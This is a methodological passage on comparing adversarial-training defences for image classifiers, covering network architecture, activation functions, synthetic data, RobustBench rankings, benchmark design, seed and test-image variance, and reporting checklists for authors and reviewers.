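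A defence tested on WRN-34-10 starts with a 3.68-point robustness advantage over a baseline tested on ResNet-18. Doubling the width of WRN-34-10 adds another 1.07 points but almost quadruples the number of parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide to robustness, however. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, is smaller than ResNet-18 but 3.07 points more robust. It is 0.61 points less robust than WRN-34-10, which is about seven times its size.

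Pang and colleagues recommend networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The table gives little support for this, because GoogleNet has no such connections and does as well as ResNet-18.

The benefit of a larger network also depends on the training recipe. With TRADES and a weight decay of 0.0005, going from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.80% to 54.39%. With a weight decay of 0.0002, the same step lowered it from 51.54% to 50.59%.

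### Depth and width

Gowal and colleagues varied depth and width separately in models trained with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy under their combination of AutoAttack's main attacks and MultiTargeted.

| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 | 51.79 | 51.78 |
| 34 | 51.18 | 51.12 | 52.91 |
| 40 | 51.89 | 52.18 | 53.19 |
| 46 | 52.02 | 52.74 | 53.24 |

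Robustness varies by 2.44 points across the grid. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 take about the same time to train, but the deeper network is 0.96 points more robust. Smaller differences between neighbouring cells may be noise between runs.

On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille found that depth matters more for adversarial training than for ordinary training. Going from ResNet-152 to ResNet-338 raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, while the same step in ordinary training raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Ordinary training gained little beyond 200 layers, but robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers.

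Their explanation is that adversarial images follow a more complex distribution than clean ones, so a network deep enough for clean images still underfits adversarial ones. Consistent with this, the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks rose by 6.1 points between 152 and 638 layers. However, the 2.4-point gain in robust accuracy exceeded the 0.5-point gain in the clean accuracy of normally trained networks partly because there was more robust error to remove. ResNet-152 had about 58% robust error and 21% clean error, so the extra layers removed about 4% of the robust error and 2% of the clean error. Underfitting is also a doubtful explanation on CIFAR-10, where larger networks help even though Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training overfits.

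### ConvNeXt and vision transformers

Newer ImageNet networks such as ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT) avoid most of the questions about batch normalisation because they use layer normalisation, which doesn't depend on the rest of the batch and works the same way in train and eval mode. Layer normalisation didn't prevent the collapse that Rebuffi and colleagues saw when training on a mix of clean and adversarial images, but Singh and colleagues trained on adversarial images alone.

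They improved the recipe in steps and repeated each step on several networks, which separates the effect of the recipe from that of the architecture. The networks with a convolutional stem first process the image with overlapping convolutions instead of cutting it into separate patches. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, conv. stem |
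|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, simple augmentation | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Start from a network trained on clean images | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

The recipe adds 11.5 to 13.7 points. Under the final recipe, ConvNeXt-T leads ViT-S by 4.6 points with the original stems and by 1.4 with convolutional ones. With convolutional stems, the order reverses between the second and third steps, from a 2.1-point lead for ViT-S to a 3.5-point lead for ConvNeXt-T, because heavy augmentation helps only ConvNeXt at 50 epochs.

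Results from different teams vary just as much. Singh and colleagues list four adversarially trained ViT-S models with accuracies from 36.56% to 44.04%, so the accuracies reported in two papers that both use "ViT-S" may differ by seven points for reasons unrelated to a defence.

Image resolution at test time is another setting to match. All these networks were trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Testing the larger ConvNeXt-B at 256 by 256, with the same ε and no retraining, raised its robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%.

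### Activation functions

An activation function transforms each feature between layers. The usual choice, ReLU, is max(0, x), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), and SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), are smooth alternatives. Earlier work on ImageNet, which Gowal and colleagues summarise, suggested that smooth functions give better gradients, which help the training attack find harder examples and improve the weight updates.

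On CIFAR-10 the benefit shrinks as the network grows. The table shows Pang and colleagues' results under AutoAttack, with a weight decay of 0.0005 throughout.

| Training and network | ReLU | Softplus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 49.06 | 50.51 | +1.45 |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 53.80 | 53.88 | +0.08 |
| TRADES, WRN-34-20 | 54.39 | 54.21 | −0.18 |
| PGD-AT, WRN-34-10 | 52.19 | 52.70 | +0.51 |
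| PGD-AT, WRN-34-20 | 53.26 | 53.64 | +0.38 |

They infer that smoothness helps most when a network has too little capacity for adversarial training. They didn't test this directly, and the changes for the larger networks are small enough that noise between runs could explain much of the pattern.

Gowal and colleagues found no benefit from Softplus on WRN-28-10, where it scored 50.61% compared with 50.80% for ReLU. SiLU scored 51.40%. They report a gain of 0.8 points from SiLU, but these figures imply 0.6. Softplus and SiLU are both smooth, so smoothness alone doesn't predict which function will help.

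Differences in weight decay can confound comparisons of activation functions. Pang and colleagues trained networks with ELU, SELU and tanh at a tenth of the usual weight decay, because the usual value made these networks perform much worse. Their lower scores under PGD-10 may be partly due to the weaker weight decay.

A defence can also modify the activations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its plug-in raises the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points under an ensemble of FGSM, PGD and a margin-based attack. That is more than the gain from replacing ResNet-18 with WRN-34-10, but all three attacks follow gradients, which a change to the activations could disrupt. The gain under AutoAttack is therefore the one to compare with the figures above.

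### A record from small changes

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues set a new record on CIFAR-10 by combining TRADES, an existing defence, with a larger network, SiLU, weight averaging and a larger batch. Their WRN-70-16 reached 57.20% under AutoAttack without extra training images, compared with a previous best of 53.74%. A WRN-34-20, the same size as the previous record holder, reached 56.86%, so most of the 3.46-point improvement didn't depend on the larger network.

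The separate experiments let us check whether the gains add up. Each row below gives the gain over the same PGD-AT baseline, a WRN-28-10 with 50.80% robust accuracy.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| WRN-34-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | 2.11 |
| Weight averaging, at its best decay rate | 1.51 |
| TRADES instead of PGD-AT | 1.11 |
| Batch of 512 instead of 128 | 0.88 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 0.60 |
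| Sum of the separate gains | 6.21 |
| Measured gain of the combined WRN-34-20 | 6.02 |

The gains are nearly additive here, whereas those from label smoothing and Softplus overlapped in Pang and colleagues' tests. The close match may be partly luck, since each figure is noisy. TRADES, the only defence on the list, accounts for less than a fifth of the sum. A paper that introduced TRADES together with the other four changes and compared the result with the plain baseline would overstate the effect of TRADES more than fivefold.

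Even the 1.11-point gap depends on tuning. When Gowal and colleagues trained PGD-AT at ε = 9.6/255 and still tested it at 8/255, it scored 51.81%, only 0.10 points below TRADES trained at 8/255. TRADES also improved with a larger training ε, reaching 52.80% at 8.8/255, so a fair comparison has to tune the training ε for both methods.

### Extra and synthetic training images

Extra training images can matter more than all five changes together. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images from a large web collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier. The robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 trained with PGD-AT rose from 50.80% to 58.41%. The run with extra images also used larger batches and longer training, but the gain was still 5.91 points when the batch size was kept at 128.

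Accuracy depends on which images such a dataset contains as well as how many. When Gowal and colleagues used a different classifier to select another 500,000 images from the same collection, accuracy rose to 59.12%. With a million images it was 58.89%, perhaps because the additional ones were less relevant to the ten classes.

Extra data can also change which defence looks better. MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives misclassified images more weight, beat PGD-AT by 1.13 points without extra images and trailed it by 0.16 points with them. A new defence trained with extra images therefore needs a baseline trained with the same images.

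Many later models train on synthetic images from a generative model. RobustBench, a public ranking that grew out of the AutoAttack ranking, lists two methods, each with three network sizes. All figures are the best known robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Method | PreActResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixing Data Augmentation*, 1 million synthetic images | 56.66 | 60.73 | 64.20 |
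| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 100 million | 58.50 | 63.38 | 66.10 |

Moving from the smallest network to the largest adds about 7.5 points in both rows. The second method, with a hundred times as many images, is only 1.8 to 2.7 points ahead. The quality of the generator probably matters too. A later WRN-70-16, trained on 50 million images from a better diffusion model, scores 70.69%.

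RobustBench has a column for extra data, but it marks models trained on synthetic images as having none, presumably because their generators were trained only on the original training set. The WRN-70-16 with 70.69% therefore has the same mark as Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 with 57.14%, which was trained without synthetic images. The number of synthetic images appears only in a note under each title. Anyone who filters by the extra-data column would treat these two models as matched.

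### The leading models on RobustBench

The table shows the top five CIFAR-10 entries in April 2026, ranked by the last column, which gives the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced.

| Model | Synthetic images | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 | 71.59 |
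| RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 |

All five are wide residual networks or variants of them, and this family normally uses batch normalisation. RobustBench doesn't list normalisation or label smoothing, so an auditor has to find both in each model's paper or code. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 98 robust models on this ranking in July 2026 and found none published after 2024.

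MeanSparse is an operator added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its features. On CIFAR-10, it seems to raise the leading model's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.57 points. Under an attack that replaces the operator's gradient with a usable approximation, however, the modified model falls to 73.10%, below the original's 73.71%. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figure and so names the modified model as the most robust. On ImageNet, the highest figure in Bunzel's data appears to be 62.12% at ε = 4/255, for MeanSparse on a Swin-L transformer, which uses layer normalisation. Given the CIFAR-10 result, this model needs testing against the same adapted attack before it can be ranked first.

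RobustBench's stated aim is to track real progress and identify overestimated robustness. It uses the same attack on every model and accepts stronger external evaluations. This makes it useful for choosing a model to download, or for checking whether a claimed accuracy has survived further attacks. But it doesn't standardise training, so a model's rank doesn't measure the effect of its defence.

Two defences trained without extra images illustrate the problem. LAS-AT, which learns how to set the training attack, ranks 43rd with 57.61% on WRN-70-16. A decoupled version of the Kullback-Leibler loss ranks 49th with 57.09% on the smaller WRN-34-10. When LAS-AT also uses WRN-34-10, it scores 56.26%, which is 0.83 points below the decoupled loss.

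The ranking is most informative where two entries match on network and data. With WRN-28-10 and 20 million synthetic images, the decoupled loss scores 67.73%, compared with 67.31% for the diffusion-model paper. In the table of leaders, RaWRN-70-16, which has a redesigned architecture, beats the ordinary WRN-70-16 by 0.38 points with the same number of synthetic images. Both leads are small enough that a difference in training settings could explain them.

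Architecture also affects how much a defence appears to reduce clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the robust CIFAR-10 models with the best ordinary classifier and found an average loss of 12.01 points. The loss fell to 7.59 points when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture, so more than a third of the apparent loss came from comparing different networks. The matching is approximate, as more than half of the architecture matches across Bunzel's four benchmarks are substitutes, such as WRN-40-8 for WRN-70-16. Bunzel also took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources and did not retrain those models on the synthetic images that many of the robust ones used. If synthetic images also raise clean accuracy, adversarial training reduces it by more than 7.59 points.

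## Designing and reporting a fair comparison

Researchers have three ways to control settings that can distort a comparison. They can train every method with the same recipe, spend the same effort tuning each method, or run a factorial experiment, training both the defence and the baseline with every combination of the settings in doubt. A defence can beat the baseline under one design and lose to it under another, because the designs measure different things.

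| Design | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe for all | Which method is better under this recipe? | The recipe may suit one method more than another |
| Equal tuning effort | How good is each method after a fixed amount of tuning? | The search may reward luck, or suit one method's settings better |
| Factorial experiment | How much does the defence add, and does that depend on other settings? | It covers only the settings and values that someone chose to vary |

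All three designs also need the same strong attacks on every model.

### One recipe for all methods

When two defences share a training recipe, the margin between them measures the effect of the defence under that recipe. A different shared recipe can give a very different margin. In Pang and colleagues' results for WRN-34-10, PGD-AT leads the faster FreeAT by 4.48 points under AutoAttack when both use a weight decay of 0.0002, and by 6.53 points when both use 0.0005.

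The FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao published in April 2026, applies this design to over twenty methods. Most are fast methods that craft each training image in a single gradient step. Pan and Yao rewrote them all in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs, with a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, and ran each method three times with different random seeds. They chose checkpoints by accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 or 2,000 images held out from the training set.

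Pan and Yao claim that using the same label smoothing and weight averaging for every method favours none of them. This holds only if both settings help every method equally, and the benchmark has no runs without smoothing to test this. Results from *SORA* allow a rough test, because it trained some of the same methods on the same network with a different recipe. *SORA* describes neither smoothing nor averaging, and its runs apparently last 30 epochs. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

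| Method | *SORA* | Pan and Yao | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT | 0.00 | 37.28 | 37.28 |
| FreeAT | 42.10 | 44.34 | 2.24 |
| ZeroGrad | 42.61 | 45.94 | 3.33 |
| N-FGSM | 43.96 | 47.77 | 3.81 |
| GradAlign | 42.49 | 47.99 | 5.50 |

FGSM-AT trains on plain single-step attacks. ZeroGrad ignores pixels with small gradients, N-FGSM adds extra noise before the step, and GradAlign penalises gradients that change direction close to an image.

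If the recipe affected all methods equally, the last column would be constant. Even without FGSM-AT, it ranges from 2.24 to 5.50 points. N-FGSM leads GradAlign by 1.47 points under one recipe, and the two are level to within noise under the other. The test can't isolate the effect of smoothing or averaging, because the schedules, training lengths and code also differ. But it shows that the choice of a shared recipe can favour some methods.

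FGSM-AT is an extreme case because it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero during training. Pan and Yao's checkpoint rule probably preserves its accuracy by selecting an epoch before the collapse. A method that never collapses gains much less from the rule.

### Weight averaging in the FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao state that every method uses weight averaging, but they list PGD-AT both with and without it. The two versions give different results on all three datasets.

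| Dataset | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, averaged | Change | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.33 | 50.49 | +6.16 | −2.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.44 | 26.90 | +5.46 | −1.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.04 | 19.77 | +2.73 | −3.30 |

The benchmark's memory figures suggest that every method except plain PGD-AT uses weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD-AT uses 1.30 GB, averaged PGD-AT uses 1.39 GB, and every other method uses at least 1.39 GB. The difference of 0.09 GB is about the size of two copies of the network's weights, and averaging has to store at least one extra copy. The other two datasets show the same pattern. Averaged PGD-AT is therefore probably the matched baseline for the fast methods.

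The configuration files should settle whether PGD-AT used averaging. Pan and Yao show on the benchmark's project page that each run loads a shared file and then one for the specific method, so a single line in PGD-AT's file could switch averaging off.

Plain PGD-AT also scores low compared with its results in other papers. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reaches 46.46% in *SORA* and 48.51% in Pang and colleagues' experiments, both apparently without averaging. A new paper that copied its baseline from one of these three sources could change its margin by up to 4.18 points by choosing a different one.

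The next table compares the fast method LIET with averaged PGD-AT and gives LIET's lead in percentage points. The last column is the 95% margin of error for the AutoAttack difference, calculated from the variation between seeds as explained below.

| Dataset | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.68 | +1.64 | −0.50 | ±0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | −7.15 | +0.33 | −0.26 | ±0.34 |
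| Tiny ImageNet | −3.27 | +0.26 | +0.11 | ±0.29 |

On CIFAR-10, LIET is more robust than averaged PGD-AT under PGD-10 but less robust under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao note this kind of discrepancy and suggest that PGD may overestimate robustness. They also write that LIET surpasses averaged PGD-AT on Tiny ImageNet, but its lead of 0.11 points is well within the margin of error. LIET's clearest advantage is its speed. A CIFAR-10 run takes 2,605 seconds, compared with 7,027 for averaged PGD-AT.

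### Equal tuning effort for each method

Using the same training recipe for every method can disadvantage a defence that needs, for example, a different learning rate. Tuning each method separately avoids this and shows what a user could achieve with a given budget. However, it compares each method together with its recipe, because the best recipe for the defence may differ from the baseline's.

Tuning effort can be measured by the number of training runs or the amount of computation, and making one equal can leave the other unequal. In Pan and Yao's timings for CIFAR-10, one run of averaged PGD-AT takes as long as 3.9 runs of the fastest method, so an equal computing budget would give the fastest method almost four times as many runs. Methods with more settings also need more runs to tune. Trying every combination of three values per setting takes 3 runs for a method with one setting and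 27 for a method with three.

Trying more settings produces a higher best score even when tuning achieves nothing. Suppose 27 settings are all equally good, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best of the 27 runs will score about 0.4 points above average by luck, compared with about 0.17 points for the best of three. To remove this bias, a researcher can choose the settings on held-out images, train the chosen version again with new seeds, and report only the new runs. The attack used for tuning also matters, because the best settings under PGD-10 can differ from the best under AutoAttack.

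*SORA* deliberately uses fixed settings for its own method and, where available, tuned settings for the baselines. It reports spending at least as much time tuning many of the baselines as tuning its own method. It argues that a fast method stops being fast if it has to be tuned again for every new dataset. By its count, a batch takes 2 forward and 2 backward passes with N-FGSM and 11 of each with ten-step PGD training, so six tuning runs of N-FGSM take more computation than one run of PGD training.

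This policy favours the baselines on the CIFAR datasets but favours *SORA* on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images in nine classes. The paper calibrated two of the method's three settings on PathMNIST, but its main table for that dataset uses the default settings for N-FGSM and for ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss. An appendix shows how tuning would have changed the results. All figures are accuracies under PGD-10, in per cent.

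| Method | PathMNIST, setting in main table | PathMNIST, best setting tried | CIFAR-10, setting in main table | CIFAR-10, best PathMNIST setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 18.84 | 37.08 | 48.73 | 39.84 |
| ELLE | 40.52 | 44.21 | 45.10 | 40.70 |
| *SORA* | 45.56 | 46.85 | 48.70 | 45.15 |

With the settings in the main table, *SORA* leads N-FGSM by 26.72 points on PathMNIST. If N-FGSM uses its best setting, the lead falls to 8.48 points. The lead over ELLE falls from 5.04 points to 1.35, which is less than the typical variation between seeds on this dataset.

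The last column supports *SORA*'s main argument, because the settings that work best on PathMNIST lower N-FGSM's result on CIFAR-10 by almost nine points. The policy is therefore reasonable for someone who wants a single setting for every dataset, but it would mislead someone who only needs a model for PathMNIST about how well N-FGSM performs. Even the tuned figure needs checking under AutoAttack, since N-FGSM with default settings scores 18.84% under PGD-10 but 1.90% under AutoAttack.

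### A factorial experiment

An invented defence illustrates what a factorial experiment adds. It scores 53.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10 network. Its recipe includes the Softplus activation, label smoothing with α = 0.1, and batch normalisation in train mode when crafting adversarial training images. The baseline scores in the table are real PGD-AT results from Pang and colleagues.

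| Baseline recipe | Baseline accuracy | Defence's apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no smoothing | 52.19 | 1.61 |
| ReLU, α = 0.1 | 52.74 | 1.06 |
| Softplus, no smoothing | 52.70 | 1.10 |
| Softplus, α = 0.1 | 53.01 | 0.79 |
| Softplus, α = 0.1, eval mode | 52.21 | 1.59 |

The defence gains 1.61 points over the plain baseline but only 0.79 over a baseline with the same details, so softplus and smoothing account for about half of the apparent gain. Matching only some details may not help. In the last row, the baseline has the same activation and smoothing but a different batch-normalisation mode, and the gain is back to 1.59 points.

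The overlap between smoothing and Softplus is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one setting depends on another. Together they add 0.82 points, 0.24 less than the sum of their separate effects. This shortfall could easily be noise, because it is calculated from four single runs. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.2, the shortfall has a standard deviation of 0.4.

None of these rows gives the defence's score without Softplus and label smoothing. If it scored 53.0% with ReLU and ordinary labels, it would beat the plain baseline by 0.81 points, and its benefit would hardly depend on the recipe. If it scored 52.3%, it would beat that baseline by only 0.11 points and would be useful mainly in combination with Softplus and label smoothing. A comparison that uses only the full recipe can't distinguish these two cases.

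A full factorial experiment trains both the defence and the baseline with every combination of k on-off settings, which requires 2^(k+1) models. Four settings require 32 models, or about 62 hours of training on one GPU at the speed of averaged PGD-AT on a ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

One run per combination is enough to estimate the average effect of the defence, because 16 runs with it can be compared with 16 without it. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points per run, the standard error of this estimate is 0.07 points. The standard error of the interaction between the defence and one setting is twice as large, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many runs.

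Exchanging whole recipes requires only four models, one for each combination of defence and recipe. This shows whether one defence outperforms the other under both recipes, but not which setting matters. Even a full factorial experiment can miss a peak at 0.2 if it tries smoothing only at 0 and 0.4, and a setting left out of the experiment may still differ between the two methods.

### Variation between training runs

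Two runs of the same code with different seeds produce models with slightly different accuracies. For two methods with n runs each and the same standard deviation s, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their averages is

margin = t · s · √(2/n)

where t comes from Student's t distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. For three runs each, t is 2.78. With s = 0.2 points, the margin is 2.78 × 0.2 × 0.816 = 0.45 points. Differences smaller than that are not distinguishable from zero at the 95% level. The last column of the table shows how large the true difference has to be for the experiment to detect it four times out of five.

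| Runs per method | Margin of error | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

A standard deviation of 0.2 is reasonable for stable methods on CIFAR-10, but unstable methods vary far more. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE averages 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27. These figures are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%, in which case no run is close to the average. Listing every run is more informative here than giving a mean and standard deviation.

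Papers also calculate the standard deviation differently. *SORA* reports an average of 15.96% and a standard deviation of 22.57 for one ZeroGrad entry. These figures fit two runs at zero and one at about 48%, if the standard deviation formula divides by the number of runs. The usual sample estimate divides by one less than the number of runs, which makes it 22% larger for three runs. Using the smaller value in the formula above would make the margin of error too narrow.

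Some statistical tests can't reach significance at the usual 0.05 level with three runs per method. The Mann-Whitney test, for example, ranks all the runs and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. There are 20 ways to split six runs between two methods with three runs each, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With five runs per method, the smallest possible value is 0.008.

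Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, used this test for networks that interpret computer-generated scenes. In one task, their method had an average worst-case error of 27 degrees, compared with 37.4 for the best baseline, but the difference was not significant with five seeds because one run was much worse than the other four. In a replication with fifteen seeds, their method beat every baseline (p ≤ 0.002). Nugent and Deng estimated that the five-seed test had only a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

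It is best to fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding runs until a difference becomes significant makes false positives more likely. Comparing many methods also makes them more likely. If twenty methods are all exactly as good as the baseline, about one will still appear to differ from it at the 95% level.

### Variation between test images

Training with more seeds doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of test images, because every run is tested on the same ones. Sampling error is needed to judge whether the existing models would rank the same way on new images, since variation between seeds only indicates whether retrained models would rank the same way on these.

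For a single model with 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.5 points. Applying this figure separately to two models would usually overstate the uncertainty in their difference, because both face the same images and tend to fail on the same ones. Only images on which exactly one model resists the attack affect the difference. If b images favour the defence and c favour the baseline, then for N test images

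difference = (b − c)/N, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/N

In the invented example, the matched lead of 0.79 points means that b exceeds c by 79 images. If the models' results differ on 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 0.62 points, so the lead is distinguishable from zero. If they differ on 2,000 images, the margin is 0.88 points, which is larger than the lead. Readers can't work out the number of differing results from the accuracies alone, so authors should release each model's result for every image.

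The lead also has to exceed the variation between seeds. With one run per method and a known standard deviation of 0.2 points, it has to be larger than 0.55 points, so the lead of 0.79 passes.

### Reporting checklist for authors

1. **Design.** State whether the comparison uses a shared recipe, equal tuning or a factorial experiment, and which question it answers.
2. **Baseline.** Say whether each baseline figure comes from another paper, a downloaded model or a new training run. Give the best published result for the same network and data next to it.
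3. **Settings.** List the full recipes of the defence and the baseline side by side and mark every difference. Release the exact configuration file for each row of results, including any exceptions to the shared settings.
4. **Data.** Give the number and source of all extra training images, including synthetic ones.
5. **Tuning.** For every method, report the values tried, the number of runs, the computing time, and the images and attack used to choose between them.
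6. **Checkpoints.** Use one selection rule for all methods and apply it to held-out images.
7. **Exchanged recipes.** Train the baseline with the defence's recipe and the defence with the baseline's.
8. **Attacks.** Test every model with AutoAttack and a long PGD attack, and add an attack adapted to the defence. State the batch-normalisation mode for the attack and for the prediction.
9. **Clean accuracy.** Measure it on the same checkpoint, in the same mode, as robust accuracy.
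10. **Seeds.** Fix their number in advance and report every run, including those that collapsed. Give the formula for the standard deviation.
11. **Uncertainty.** Give a 95% interval for the difference between the methods, and release the results for each test image.
12. **Cost.** Report training time and memory for every method, and count the tuning runs.

### Checklist for reviewers

1. **Find the matched baseline.** Recalculate the lead against the row that shares the most settings with the defence, even if the abstract uses another row.
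2. **Check the baseline's strength.** For example, PGD-AT with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 can reach about 48.5% under AutoAttack without weight averaging or extra images. A much lower figure needs an explanation.
3. **Look for impossible rows.** Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy for the same models. One row for the method AAER in *SORA* lists 33.03% clean accuracy and 43.96% under AutoAttack, so the two averages probably cover different runs.
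4. **Compare the attacks.** See whether the ranking changes between PGD and AutoAttack.
5. **Compare the lead with its margin of error.** With three seeds and typical variation, a lead below about 0.45 points is not evidence of an improvement.
6. **Ask for one more experiment.** If the authors can add only one, it should be the baseline trained with the defence's full recipe.
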